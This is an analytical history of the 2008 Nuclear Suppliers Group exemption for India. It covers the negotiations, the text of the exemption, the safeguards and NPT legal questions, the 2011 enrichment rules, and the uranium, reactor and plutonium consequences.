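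In *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), Mukherjee said that India remained committed to its voluntary moratorium on testing and would not use nuclear weapons first. He also said that India would not be a source of enrichment or reprocessing technology for others and would sign an Additional Protocol for its civilian facilities. He called for all countries to eliminate nuclear weapons on a fixed timetable.

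The Congressional Research Service points out that this was existing policy and committed India to nothing new. The day before, a spokesman for Singh's party had said that India was ready to test "not once, not twice but a hundred times" if its interests required it. Mukherjee told the Lok Sabha, in a statement about the American deal, that India had a sovereign right to test and that only its own moratorium kept it from doing so.

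Several governments nevertheless said the statement had been decisive, probably because it gave them something to show their own parliaments. The Dutch foreign minister described India's promises in a letter to parliament on 9 September, published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications service. Goff said the statement had met New Zealand's concerns "to a significant degree", according to Scoop's *Nuclear Suppliers Group approves Indian exemption* (2008). Ireland had argued that a declaration could not replace an explicit link between India's promises and the exemption. The suppliers mentioned the statement in their decision, but India made sure the decision did not incorporate it.

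### The last night, and China's part

Norway and the Netherlands gave way on Friday 5 September, once the draft mentioned Mukherjee's statement. Switzerland followed at about one in the morning. Varadarajan (2008) reports in *China 'overestimated' the strength of India's critics at NSG* that Austria, China, Ireland, Japan and New Zealand were still holding out when the meeting adjourned for the night.

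Condoleezza Rice, the US Secretary of State, had telephoned foreign governments throughout the meeting, and American diplomats now made another round of formal approaches. Japan agreed first, then China, then the last three. The group adopted the exemption shortly before noon on Saturday. A diplomat told Reuters that the decision met with complete silence, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*.

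The participants disagreed about what China had been doing. A diplomat from one of the six thought China wanted to delay the exemption until India walked away, and that it hoped the six would take the blame. He said Chinese delegates had quietly supported the six and then proposed many small changes of their own on Friday. One would have allowed "other states", meaning Pakistan, to seek the same treatment, and almost every other member, including the six, opposed it. Late that evening the Chinese asked for an adjournment to get instructions, and at midnight their two senior diplomats left the room. Other delegates thought China had behaved moderately and was annoyed that the Americans had not consulted it earlier.

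Bush reportedly telephoned President Hu Jintao before the final session. India's national security adviser complained publicly that Chinese leaders had promised not to be a problem, according to Dawn's *India disappointed by China's role*. China's foreign minister said he was shocked by the accusation and that his government had told India of its support before the group reached consensus. It had done so, but only a few hours before. Both readings of China's behaviour fit what happened, and under either one China was unwilling to block the exemption alone.

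### Why the veto went unused

Irish politicians understood the power of the consensus rule well before 2008. In May 2006 a member of parliament told a minister that Ireland would have the chance to block the deal at the NSG (Oireachtas, 2006). A motion before the parliament's foreign affairs committee in January 2007 called on the government to oppose any exemption. American diplomats had been lobbying the Irish government since at least October 2005.

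France's veto had mattered in the 1970s because France was a major exporter. None of the six exported power reactors, so once the six consented, the large suppliers could trade with India without their cooperation.

A government that used its veto would also have faced the anger of the United States and India alone, while every NPT member shared the benefit. Objecting was therefore much easier in a group, and each country that gave way left the others more exposed. *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation* (Varadarajan, 2008) cites an Indian official who said that the holdouts would remain a problem as long as they stayed together, but that none of them wanted to be "the last man standing". The Americans spent Friday night lobbying them one at a time in small committees.

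The Irish Times' *Higgins accuses Government of 'rolling over' on Indian nuclear deal* reports that the Irish foreign minister, Micheál Martin, later gave parliament a similar explanation. He said it had become clear that a very large majority of suppliers, including several that usually agreed with Ireland, favoured the exemption, so Ireland had "reluctantly" accepted it. Because the NSG decides by consensus, Ireland could have blocked the exemption however many others favoured it, but its government treated being outnumbered as a reason to give in.

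The six had also weakened their position by accepting an exemption in principle. They were bargaining over its terms, so each small change gave one of them a reason to settle. A European diplomat whose government had joined "very reluctantly" said it did so mainly because of two assurances: that no supplier then intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment, and that all of them would consider whether India was keeping its promises before approving a sale. He also said his country had been "leaned on at the highest levels".

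Delay would probably have been their best tactic. Congress was due to adjourn for the year on 26 September, and Bush had four months left in office. The Carnegie Endowment had recommended in August that the group defer its decision. A government could have asked for a third meeting without openly opposing India, and China seems to have wanted one. But the chair extended the September meeting by a day. The six may also have doubted that a veto would stop nuclear sales to India, because Russia had already shown it would sell without the group's consent. A refusal could have stopped the United States from selling but left Russia free to sell without any new promises from India.

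### The votes in Congress

Bush sent the cooperation agreement to Congress on 10 September. The law required the agreement to be before Congress for 30 days of continuous session before a vote, and fewer than 30 days remained. Berman had warned against giving French and Russian firms a head start. That concern was now a reason to hurry, because the NSG exemption allowed all its members to trade with India, and only the Americans still needed a law to do so.

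Congress waived the waiting period. Berman agreed to help after Rice promised him that winning a ban on enrichment and reprocessing sales to countries outside the NPT would be the United States' "highest priority" at the next NSG meeting. The House approved the agreement on 27 September by 298 votes to 117. The Senate followed on 1 October by 86 to 13, after rejecting an amendment to state plainly that another Indian test would end American trade. The bill's managers said existing law already made this clear.

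France signed its own agreement with India on 30 September 2008, the day before the Senate voted on the bill approving the US agreement. Bush signed the bill on 8 October. Rice and Mukherjee signed the agreement two days later, and it entered into force on 6 December.

### What each side predicted

Supporters started from India's record as an exporter. India had built a large nuclear industry and, unlike Pakistan, had not sold weapons technology to other countries. Goff agreed with them on this. In a statement on 6 September 2008, Singh went further and called the exemption a recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials". That claim was harder to accept after the 1974 test and the smuggled heavy water.

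They also argued that partial inspection was better than none. In *NSG Waiver for India*, Srivastava (2008) argued that asking India to join the NPT was futile because India would not disarm, and that the realistic choice was to separate the weapons programme and inspect the rest. He expected India to build all its future power reactors on the civilian side, so that safeguards would eventually cover about 90% of its facilities. Others predicted that nuclear power would reduce India's demand for oil and gas and slow the growth of its carbon emissions.

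Srivastava was right that insisting on full-scope safeguards had not changed India's position in thirty years. But his 90% figure depended on Indian decisions that the separation plan did not require. It also counted facilities, which is a poor measure of weapons production if the plutonium comes from the few that stay closed to inspectors.

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, was the best-known critic. Kimball (2008) called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". He argued that nuclear trade was supposed to be a benefit for countries that accepted the NPT's obligations, and that India would now receive it without accepting them. India had not signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, was still producing material for weapons, and had made political promises where NPT members had made legally binding ones. In *Missed Opportunity*, Sharon Squassoni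 (2008) of the Carnegie Endowment also blamed American pressure for a serious blow to the non-proliferation regime. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, argued that the exemption broke both the NPT and the principle on new supplies that the treaty's members had adopted in 1995.

Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had the best claim to feel cheated, because they had opened their whole programmes to inspection in the 1990s. All three belonged to the NSG, but none led the resistance to the exemption. South Africa spoke warmly at the IAEA's board about bringing India into the mainstream. Argentina and Brazil used the drafting in Vienna mainly to protect their own access to enrichment and reprocessing technology. This suggests that the three countries felt less wronged than Kimball's argument implied, though it doesn't refute him, since his worry was about how governments would behave in future.

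Kimball predicted that imported fuel would free India's scarce uranium for bombs, and that Pakistan would respond by expanding its own weapons programme. Supporters of the exemption could reply that weapons need far less uranium than power stations do, so India already had enough for any arsenal it was likely to want, even without imported fuel. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about India's intentions, which neither could observe.

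Kimball also expected the exemption to be narrower in practice than on paper, because he thought most suppliers would refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology and would very likely stop all trade if India tested another nuclear weapon. Indian officials took comfort from the consensus rule that had failed the six, since a single friendly supplier could block a collective decision to end trade. Arms Control Wonk (2008) warned that India and the suppliers held incompatible beliefs about what would follow a test.

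## What the exemption says and what it leaves out

The IAEA circulated the suppliers' decision of 6 September 2008, which has five numbered paragraphs, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008). The decision clearly allows suppliers to sell to India's inspected civil facilities. It is much vaguer about what happens if India breaks its promises, because the governments never agreed on that.

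### Clause by clause

The first paragraph lists general aims and notes "the energy needs of India". The second sets out seven steps that India had "voluntarily taken":

- deciding to separate its civil facilities from its military ones and to declare the civil ones to the IAEA
- negotiating a safeguards agreement and getting the IAEA board's approval
- committing to an Additional Protocol for its civil facilities
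- not passing enrichment or reprocessing technology to states without it, and supporting efforts to limit its spread
- setting up effective export controls
- aligning its control lists and rules with the NSG's, and committing to follow the group's guidelines
- continuing its moratorium on testing, and its readiness to work on a treaty banning production of weapons material

Several of these steps are only decisions or promises, so India could take them before anything changed in practice. For instance, it had decided to declare its civil facilities, but twelve days after the exemption an IAEA spokesperson told the Arms Control Association that India had not yet declared them. The word "voluntarily" also suited India, because it implied that India was not obliged to take these steps.

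Paragraph 3 links the steps to the exemption. The suppliers adopted their new policy "based on the commitments and actions mentioned above" and "without prejudice to national positions thereon". Mukherjee had repeated those commitments the day before. "Based on" gives the suppliers' reason for acting but, unlike "on condition that", does not make the exemption depend on India keeping its promises. "Without prejudice" lets each government keep its own view of those promises, so Japan could treat the moratorium as a condition of trade even if another supplier did not.

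The suppliers then lifted three parts of the 1992 rule for India: the full-scope condition in paragraph 4(a), the safety exception in 4(b) and the grandfather clause in 4(c). Without the condition, the exceptions were unnecessary, and Russia would no longer have to justify supplying fuel by describing a shortage as a safety problem. But suppliers may sell only for peaceful purposes and "for use in IAEA safeguarded civil nuclear facilities". For India, they had returned to the item-specific safeguards of 1978. They can provide fuel for Tarapur or build a new reactor that India opens to inspection, but they cannot sell anything for the eight power reactors that India kept closed to inspection. The same limit applies to dual-use goods.

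The rest of the guidelines still apply to India, including each supplier's right to add its own conditions. At each plenary, suppliers must also notify one another of the trigger-list transfers to India that they have approved. This helps them track the trade but gives them no chance to object before a sale is approved. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the exemption left decisions about nuclear trade with India "almost entirely up to individual governments".

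### What changed between the drafts

The United States circulated its first draft of the exemption in March 2006. Under that draft, published by the Arms Control Association (2006), a supplier could sell to India as long as it was "satisfied that India continues to fully meet" its commitments. The draft also described the safeguards on India's civil facilities as lasting "in perpetuity".

Both phrases were gone from the draft by August 2008. Kimball (2008), in *U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines*, blamed Indian demands for their removal. In 2006 he had complained that the earlier draft left each supplier to judge India's conduct for itself. The new draft was weaker still, because it didn't require suppliers to make any judgement before selling.

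The August draft and the adopted text differ in several places:

| Subject | US draft, August 2008 | Adopted text, September 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| The NPT | Suppliers support its "objectives" | Suppliers support its "provisions and objectives" |
| India's standing | "A contributing partner in the non-proliferation regime" | No such description |
| Link to India's promises | "In view of the above" | "Based on the commitments and actions mentioned above" |
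| Enrichment and reprocessing | Covered only by the guidelines in general | Paragraphs 6 and 7 of the guidelines expressly apply |
| Reports on sales | None | Suppliers notify one another at each plenary |
| If a problem arises | Suppliers consult through regular channels | Suppliers meet if any one of them sees a need, then follow paragraph 16 |
| Changes to the guidelines | "Participation of India in the decisions" | "Consultations with India" |

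Some of these changes first appeared in a revised draft of 31 August. Kimball (2008), in *Revised U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group*, called the draft's new paragraphs on information and consultation cosmetic, since the guidelines already allowed suppliers to meet after a nuclear test. Varadarajan (2008), in *New NSG draft has small but significant changes*, replied that the critics had overlooked substantive changes to single words. He counted the word "provisions" as a concession by India, because the NPT's provisions contain the distinction between nuclear-weapon states and other states.

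Kimball was right about what mattered most to the objectors, since neither the revision nor the final text restored the 2006 requirement that a seller first satisfy itself about India's conduct. Varadarajan also had a point, because the last change in the table turned out to matter in 2011.

### If India tested a weapon tomorrow

If India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that inspectors have never entered, it would not break the NPT, which it never joined. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in August 2008 that the same test by a non-nuclear-weapon state inside the treaty would be an obvious case of non-compliance. India's test would not break its safeguards agreement either, because the agreement forbids explosive use only of the items it covers, and inspections of the civil reactors could continue as usual.

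India would, however, have ended the moratorium on which the suppliers partly based the exemption. If one supplier thought this called for consultations, they would all have to meet. Strictly, meeting is the only thing the exemption requires of them, and even that is a political commitment, since the guidelines are voluntary.

The suppliers would then follow paragraph 16 of the guidelines, as published by the IAEA in the 2007 edition, which was in use when they adopted the exemption. During the consultations, no supplier should do anything that could undermine measures the others might take, and each should "consider suspending" its own deliveries. A Russian company should therefore not sign a contract to replace American fuel during that time. But it could probably keep delivering under an existing contract if its government had considered a suspension and decided against it.

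After the consultations the suppliers "should agree on an appropriate response", which could include ending all nuclear transfers to India. But any one government could prevent a collective cut-off by withholding its consent, just as any one could block the lifting of the restriction on India before 2008. If the suppliers failed to agree, the exemption would continue, no supplier would have to stop selling, and India would not have to return any reactors or unused fuel.

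The exemption permits sales to India but doesn't require them, so each supplier may stop at any time without the others' agreement, subject to its own contracts. If India tested a nuclear weapon, the Hyde Act would require the United States to stop unless the President intervened. Japan would probably stop too. *Text, Analysis, and Response to NSG "Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India"* (Kimball, 2008) reports that after the vote in Vienna, Japan called ending trade "the logical consequence" of a test.

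New Zealand went further and declared its "expectation" that the exemption would "become null and void" if India tested. But no clause in the exemption has that effect, and one member's expectation does not bind the others. The words "without prejudice to national positions" allow New Zealand to hold this view and other suppliers to reject it. New Zealand's prime minister, Helen Clark, described the position more accurately when she said that a test "could trigger a meeting and cause a decision to review", as Rediff reported. If New Zealand alone acted on its declaration, it would stop only its own exports, which would have little effect on India.

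The result would therefore depend mainly on Russia and France, which would have fewer competitors in India if others left. Russia shipped fuel to India in 2001 over the objections of nearly the whole group, which gives India some reason to expect that at least one seller would remain. But a nuclear test would be a much more public provocation than a fuel shipment, and Russia might not want to defend it.

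### "Corrective measures"

Suppliers that stopped deliveries would also have to consider how India might respond. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) took effect on 11 May 2009. Its preamble describes reliable access to foreign fuel as part of "an essential basis" for India's consent to inspection. It adds that India "may take corrective measures" to keep its civil reactors running if foreign supplies are disrupted. India's experience at Tarapur helps explain why it wanted this wording.

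The agreement doesn't define corrective measures. India might burn fuel from a reserve or buy it from another country, and nobody would object to either. But according to *IAEA-Indian Nuclear Safeguards Agreement* (Kimball, McGoldrick and Scheinman, 2008), Indian officials suggested that India could also end safeguards, even if the suppliers had stopped deliveries because of an Indian test. Ending safeguards would not provide fuel for the reactors, but it would let India use the plutonium in the spent fuel for weapons.

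The operative part of the agreement gives this reading little support. Paragraph 52(c), which officials cited, only obliges India to report a disruption caused by another party's breach of an arrangement with India. Paragraph 4, which they also cited, calls India's arrangements with suppliers "essential" to the agreement's objective but does not give India a right to leave if those arrangements fail. Their best argument was probably paragraph 30(f), under which safeguards on material end if the relevant terms no longer apply, "by expiration of this Agreement or otherwise". "Otherwise" is vague, but it is a weak basis for a right that other paragraphs seem to exclude. Under paragraph 32, safeguards on a listed facility end only after India and the IAEA have "jointly determined" that it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity. Under paragraph 109, the agreement lasts until safeguards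 have ended on every item or both sides agree to terminate it.

Kimball and his co-authors therefore concluded that India could not legally withdraw anything on its own. They still wanted India to accept this publicly before the IAEA's board voted, and the board to delete "corrective measures" if India refused. The board approved the agreement with the phrase still in it.

Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, tried to settle the question on the day of the vote in his *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. He said that the agreement was of indefinite duration and that safeguards could end only on the grounds it provided, which were the same as in other agreements of its kind. He called the preamble "contextual background", but he also said that the agreement should be read "as an integral whole".

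India used that last remark to argue that the preamble mattered too. Its representative said that the agreement "speaks for itself" and that India would implement it strictly according to its provisions (Varadarajan, 2008). This left open whether those provisions allowed India to withdraw a reactor.

ElBaradei had the stronger legal position. A preamble can help interpret a treaty's operative clauses, but it cannot normally create a right that those clauses do not grant. India might appeal to general treaty law, for example by claiming that circumstances had fundamentally changed. International courts have been very reluctant to accept that claim, and it would be particularly weak if India had caused the change by testing.

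Enforcing the agreement would be harder. The IAEA's board could find India in non-compliance and call on it to let the inspectors back in, but a country that had already lost all its suppliers would have little more trade to lose. If one supplier went on selling, India would have a reason to keep the inspectors, as it did at Tarapur in 1993. The automatic cut-off that the objectors wanted might have deterred India from testing, but if India had tested anyway, the cut-off would have removed one of its main reasons to keep its civil reactors under inspection. Carter made a similar argument in 1980 when he decided to go on supplying Tarapur.

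Some governments were also unhappy that the list of facilities attached to the agreement was blank. India would add facilities "on the basis of its sole determination" and would file its declaration of civil facilities only once it had decided that the conditions were right. Austria, speaking also for Costa Rica, the Netherlands and Norway, complained to the board of an "empty shell", according to an American cable published by WikiLeaks. Kimball and colleagues objected that no earlier safeguards agreement had depended on purely commercial conditions.

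ElBaradei defended the arrangement as an "umbrella" that could cover new facilities without a separate agreement for each. By then, India had circulated a plan naming 14 reactors. India could change its mind about a reactor before listing it, but could not lawfully remove it from the list unilaterally afterward.

### Did the exemption breach the NPT?

WILPF said the exemption violated the NPT's rules. The provision most directly at issue is Article III.2, which lets parties supply a non-nuclear-weapon state only if the nuclear material is subject to "the safeguards required by this Article". Article III.1 requires the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon members to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. If "the safeguards required" means safeguards on all of the recipient's peaceful nuclear material, any sale to India is unlawful, whatever the NSG decides.

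The Zangger Committee adopted the other reading, that item-specific safeguards are enough. The exemption meets that requirement, because it allows sales only to safeguarded facilities. This reading fits the parties' behaviour much better, since they exported on that basis for years. If Article III.2 had always required full-scope safeguards, Canada would not have had to argue for them in 1975 with suppliers already in the treaty. The parties would also have had little reason to adopt them as a new principle twenty years later.

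The parties did not resolve the question at their 2010 conference. They urged one another to keep their exports "in full conformity" with Article III, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but a government could accept that wording while holding either view.

Kimball relied on Article I instead, arguing that suppliers would be helping a weapons programme if their fuel freed India's own uranium for bombs. Article I binds only the five nuclear-weapon states, so the argument could not apply to every supplier. It would also rule out almost any fuel sale to a country outside the treaty that has a weapons programme, because the sale would save that country some uranium, yet Article III.2 sets terms on which parties may make such sales. However, the treaty's drafters may not have been thinking of a country outside the treaty that already had bombs. The argument would be stronger if a supplier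 knew that India was short of uranium for weapons and would use the fuel to make up the difference.

The exemption conflicts much more clearly with the 1995 conference decision, because India offered neither the full-scope safeguards nor the binding renunciation of nuclear weapons that the decision called for. The decision was a political commitment and did not amend the treaty, so the suppliers probably broke no law. But the conference adopted it alongside the indefinite extension of the NPT. By exempting India thirteen years later, the suppliers went back on a commitment that states without nuclear weapons could reasonably regard as part of what they received for agreeing to that extension.

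### The 2011 rules and the "clean" exemption

In 2008, paragraphs 6 and 7 of the guidelines still called only for suppliers to "exercise restraint" over enrichment and reprocessing technology, with a few conditions on what the buyer did with it. Once the exemption lifted the full-scope condition, a supplier could in principle have sold India an enrichment plant, as long as the plant was under inspection.

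The suppliers closed that opening in June 2011, at a meeting in Noordwijk, the Netherlands. Their new paragraph 6, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), sets six criteria for a buyer of this technology. First, the buyer must be a party to the NPT and in full compliance with it. The other criteria concern its safeguards record, export controls, physical protection and nuclear safety, and an agreement with the supplier that includes safeguards in perpetuity. A separate clause requires full-scope safeguards.

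Bush called for tighter rules after investigators exposed the smuggling network that sold Pakistani enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so the rules were not originally aimed at India. He wanted to stop all sales of the technology to countries that did not already have it, but almost every other supplier objected, according to Hibbs's *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (2011). The group worked on criteria for buyers instead and had a draft by 2008. Turkey, which planned a large nuclear program, objected to wording that asked suppliers to consider a region's stability and whether a buyer had a credible reason to want the technology. The group removed that wording, but Hibbs thinks this made no practical difference because suppliers may still consider "any relevant factors". South Africa was the last member to agree to the criteria.

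Varadarajan (2011) wrote in *NSG ends India's 'clean' waiver* that the new rules would "effectively nullify" the exemption for this technology. "Clean" was the Indian government's word for an exemption without conditions. According to domain-b's *India expects NSG members to abide by 2008 clean waiver* (2011), the external affairs minister, S. M. Krishna, told the Lok Sabha in August that the suppliers had agreed in 2008 to transfer "all technologies which are consistent with their national law". He said they had known then that India was outside the NPT, so the 2008 decision remained the basis of their cooperation with India.

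Hibbs considers the complaint mistaken. The exemption expressly kept sensitive exports under paragraphs 6 and 7, and the suppliers had told India that they meant to tighten both. The wording also supports him, because the exemption lifts paragraphs 4(a) to 4(c) of a particular edition of the guidelines but makes sales to India subject to the other provisions "as revised". This most naturally means that later changes would apply to India too. India had also committed to following the group's guidelines, so it had in effect promised to observe a rule that barred sales to itself.

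Krishna's complaint is more understandable as a political one. In 2008 suppliers could decide for themselves whether to sell India this technology. In 2011 they agreed that none of them should, using a criterion they knew India could not meet without giving up its weapons. Under the August 2008 draft, India could have claimed a part in that decision. The final text gave it only consultations with the chair, and many suppliers refused its request to drop or qualify the NPT criterion. Dropping that criterion would not have been enough, because India also lacked full-scope safeguards and more than one supplier had recently refused dual-use goods to Indian organisations. The new rules called for particular restraint after such refusals.

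India lost little in practice, because it already had both technologies and American officials had told the Senate in 2005 that they did not intend to provide either. French and Russian sales were also unlikely. Kimball told Reuters, in a report carried by Businessworld, that the matter was "about prestige" and that India had no technical need for the equipment. According to the Arms Control Association, the US ambassador in New Delhi said on 30 June, about a week after the United States had joined the consensus for the new rules, that the Obama administration "strongly and vehemently" supported the clean waiver.

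## What India and its suppliers got from the exemption

In 2008 India badly needed uranium, though it could do without foreign enrichment plants. Foreign sellers ended the uranium shortage within about four years, and inspectors gained access to eight more Indian reactors. American companies, whose government had done most of the lobbying, have not built a reactor in India since. The effect on India's weapons, which supporters and opponents of the exemption had argued about most, is the hardest to establish.

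### Uranium from four countries, and then Australia

Shortly after the joint statement of July 2005, an Indian official told the BBC that his country was desperate because it had only enough nuclear fuel to last until the end of 2006. *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006), by four physicists from India and Pakistan, calculated that India was relying on an old uranium stockpile that would run out by 2007. India got past that date by running its reactors below capacity, which its Planning Commission blamed on a lack of uranium, according to *India's Worsening Uranium Shortage* (2007), a report from PNNL, an American government laboratory.

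The French company AREVA agreed to sell India 300 tonnes of uranium in December 2008, three months after the exemption, and had delivered it by March 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. Russia followed in 2009 with a contract for 2,000 tonnes as fuel pellets. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, agreed to supply 2,100 tonnes by 2014 and another 5,000 tonnes between 2015 and 2019.

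Canada, which had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test, also resumed nuclear exports to India. The mining company Cameco supplied uranium under a five-year contract from 2015. In March 2026 it agreed to deliver nearly 22 million pounds of uranium oxide between 2027 and 2035, for about C$2.6 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Australia agrees to export uranium to India* (2026). That is about 940 tonnes of uranium a year, more than three times what India's own mines produced in 2006.

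The early deliveries soon helped raise output. India's reactors generated about half of what they could have in 2008–09 and about four-fifths three years later. India was also opening new mines, so imports weren't the only cause of the increase.

Australia, which had refused to sell uranium to countries outside the NPT, took much longer. It signed an agreement with India in 2014 that took effect in November 2015. An Australian parliamentary committee then recommended holding back sales until India had met conditions on its nuclear regulator, routine inspections and plans for dismantling old reactors. The two governments signed the last administrative arrangement on 9 July 2026. They did not say how much uranium Australia would sell or when (Graham-McLay, 2026, *Australia agrees to sell uranium to India, ending a long stalemate*).

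Graham-McLay attributes the delay to worries that the uranium could end up in weapons. The Week's *What made Australia finally decide to sell uranium to India?* (2026) credits a new Indian nuclear law, the SHANTI Act of December 2025, with removing the obstacle. The committee's conditions were largely about regulation, so the new law plausibly explains the timing. Worries about weapons better explain why Australia was so cautious at first.

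All five sellers belong to the NSG, so this trade depended on the exemption.

### Russian reactors, but no American ones

Indian officials also expected many new reactors. In June 2009 the state-owned operator, the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, said it aimed for 60 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*. Two-thirds of this would come from pressurised water reactors, the type that foreign companies were offering. By December 2011 the government was telling parliament that 27.5 gigawatts was more realistic. In 2026 India had about 8.8 gigawatts, and nuclear power supplied roughly 3% of its electricity, the same share as twenty years earlier.

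Russia is the only supplier that has started building reactors in India under the exemption. Its first two at Kudankulam were allowed under the grandfather clause, but it needed the exemption for the next four, which it began building in 2017 and 2021. Wadhwa (2026) singles out Russia as the partner building reactors at scale. AREVA signed a framework agreement in December 2010 for the first two of six planned reactors, but French executives worried about India's law on liability for accidents, and construction has not started.

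American companies had the same worry. Most countries with nuclear power make a plant's operator solely liable for an accident. The company that sold the reactor owes the victims nothing, even if a faulty part caused the damage, and sets its price on that assumption. India's parliament departed from this practice in August 2010. Two months earlier, an Indian court had given short prison sentences to former managers of the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984, and few members of parliament wanted to appear soft on foreign companies.

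The new law let the operator recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused an accident. Another clause preserved claims under other Indian laws, which might have allowed victims to sue the supplier directly for any amount. A firm that sold a pump for a few million dollars could not rule out a claim many times larger. India signed an international convention on nuclear liability that October and issued regulations in November 2011, but later that month the State Department said the issue was still unresolved.

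India reportedly refused to sign contracts with American companies until the two governments had settled the terms for reprocessing. In July 2010 the United States agreed that India could reprocess American-supplied fuel at two new plants under IAEA safeguards, a concession India never secured for the fuel at Tarapur. The companies still got no orders. Westinghouse signed a memorandum in June 2012 to negotiate preliminary work on a site, but it had no construction contract when India changed its liability law in December 2025.

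The liability law was probably not the only obstacle. In a September 2008 letter, India promised to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity from American firms, but said the terms must allow affordable electricity. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 after huge cost overruns on reactors in the United States, so it might have struggled to meet that condition under any liability law. The French project has also made little progress, even though the French state backs the seller and could absorb a claim more easily than a private company.

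The SHANTI Act (Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India) capped the liability of equipment suppliers and allowed private companies to build and run nuclear plants. On 14 August 2026 the government published draft rules for these projects. A company would first get approval in principle, which would let it engage a reactor vendor, secure land and start preliminary work. It would then need a formal licence, and regulators could halt the project at key stages from design to operation. Business Standard's *India opens nuclear power sector to proven foreign reactor technology* (2026) reports that the draft would allow foreign designs with a track record. India's only US-designed reactors are still the two that General Electric built at Tarapur in the 1960s, and no others are under construction.

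The exemption allowed American companies to sell to India, but it could not make India buy on terms the companies would accept. Russia got the same permission with far less diplomatic effort and used it more.

### What inspectors can now see

When the suppliers met in 2008, safeguards covered four working Indian reactors, two at Tarapur and two Canadian-designed ones in Rajasthan. Two more, at Kudankulam, would come under safeguards when Russia finished them. India brought the other eight reactors on its civilian list under safeguards in stages, ending with two at Narora in 2014. President Obama had certified in February 2010 that India's declaration to the IAEA was consistent with its separation plan.

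India had 24 operating reactors in July 2026. The eight it kept off the list are still closed to inspectors, so inspections can cover at most sixteen, or two-thirds. This is well short of the 90% of facilities that Srivastava expected inspectors to reach eventually. The share will rise if India puts most of its planned reactors on the civilian side, as it must with any that use foreign fuel.

Mian and colleagues estimated that without the plan, India would have had sixteen uninspected power reactors producing a total of about 2,200 kg of plutonium a year. With it, the uninspected total would fall to about 1,250 kg. This is a substantial cut, but it limits India's weapons much less than it seems to. Power reactors produce reactor-grade plutonium, which contains more of the isotopes that make a bomb harder to design but can still explode. At 8 kg per weapon, the reactors that remained uninspected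 could supply material for some 150 weapons a year, far more than India has ever tried to build.

India also kept the plutonium that the newly inspected reactors had made before inspections began. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* estimates that India has separated about 9.9 tonnes of plutonium, give or take 5.3 tonnes, from its uninspected power reactors, and classes it as a strategic reserve not directly available for weapons. Only about 0.4 tonnes of India's separated plutonium is under safeguards.

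Dhruva, the reactor that makes India's weapons plutonium, is still closed to inspectors. So are the enrichment plant that produces fuel for nuclear submarines and the fast breeder reactor at Kalpakkam, near Madras. The breeder's plutonium-fueled core is surrounded by a blanket of uranium-238, and neutrons escaping from the core turn some of the blanket into plutonium pure enough for weapons. Mian and colleagues calculated that the reactor could make about 130 kg a year, enough for 25 to 30 weapons and about four times India's output in 2006. Kakodkar, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, had said that the breeder could not go on the civilian list, partly because India needed it to maintain a minimum deterrent.

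The physicists expected India to finish the breeder reactor in 2010, but India did not announce that it had begun loading fuel until March 2024. The reactor therefore cannot have added much to the weapons stockpile yet. It could still become the largest source of new weapons material.

### Does foreign fuel free Indian uranium for bombs?

K. Subrahmanyam, a former head of India's National Security Advisory Board, argued in December 2005 that India should put as many power reactors as possible on the civilian list, run them on imported fuel and save its own uranium for weapons plutonium. Critics warned that the exemption would let India do this.

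The table gives Mian and colleagues' estimates of the uranium at stake, in tonnes a year. The last column adds back the roughly 300 tonnes that the inspected heavy-water reactors would have needed from Indian mines if India could not import uranium.

| | 2006 | After 2014, with imports | After 2014, without imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors using Indian uranium | 430 | 338 | about 640 |
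| Weapons reactors and enrichment | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Total demand for Indian uranium | 475 | about 380 | about 680 |
| Indian production | under 300 | 450–500, if new mines opened | 450–500, if new mines opened |
| Balance | short by over 175 | 70–120 to spare | short by about 180–230 |

The weapons reactors, CIRUS and Dhruva, used 35 tonnes of uranium in 2006, about 7% of the total, so supporters of the exemption were right that India could keep them running without imports. Imports would matter to the weapons programme mainly if India wanted to produce plutonium much faster.

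India could make weapon-grade plutonium in one of its power reactors that are closed to inspectors. Fuel normally stays in a reactor long enough for unwanted isotopes to build up in the plutonium. If the operators remove the fuel after it has released a seventh of the usual energy, the plutonium is still weapon-grade, but the reactor uses fuel seven times as fast. A 220-megawatt reactor would then use 222 tonnes of uranium a year instead of 32 and make about 200 kg of weapon-grade plutonium, enough for 40 weapons at 5 kg each.

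The extra 190 tonnes would be enough to run about six ordinary reactors of the same size. Without imports, India would have had to give up the electricity from those reactors to make the additional plutonium, but it could lose much less by running inspected reactors on foreign fuel. The critics were right in the sense that foreign fuel reduces the electricity India must give up for a larger arsenal, even though no foreign uranium goes into the weapons.

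The surplus in the table is too small to run one reactor in this mode all year. Mian and colleagues thought it could run one part-time, producing 60 to 100 kg of plutonium a year, enough for 12 to 20 weapons. India could stretch its supply by reusing uranium from spent fuel, but its refuelling machines might not work fast enough. *Atoms for War?* (Tellis 2006) quotes other critics who claimed that the agreement would let India increase its output from between six and ten bombs a year to several dozen, but Tellis disagreed with them.

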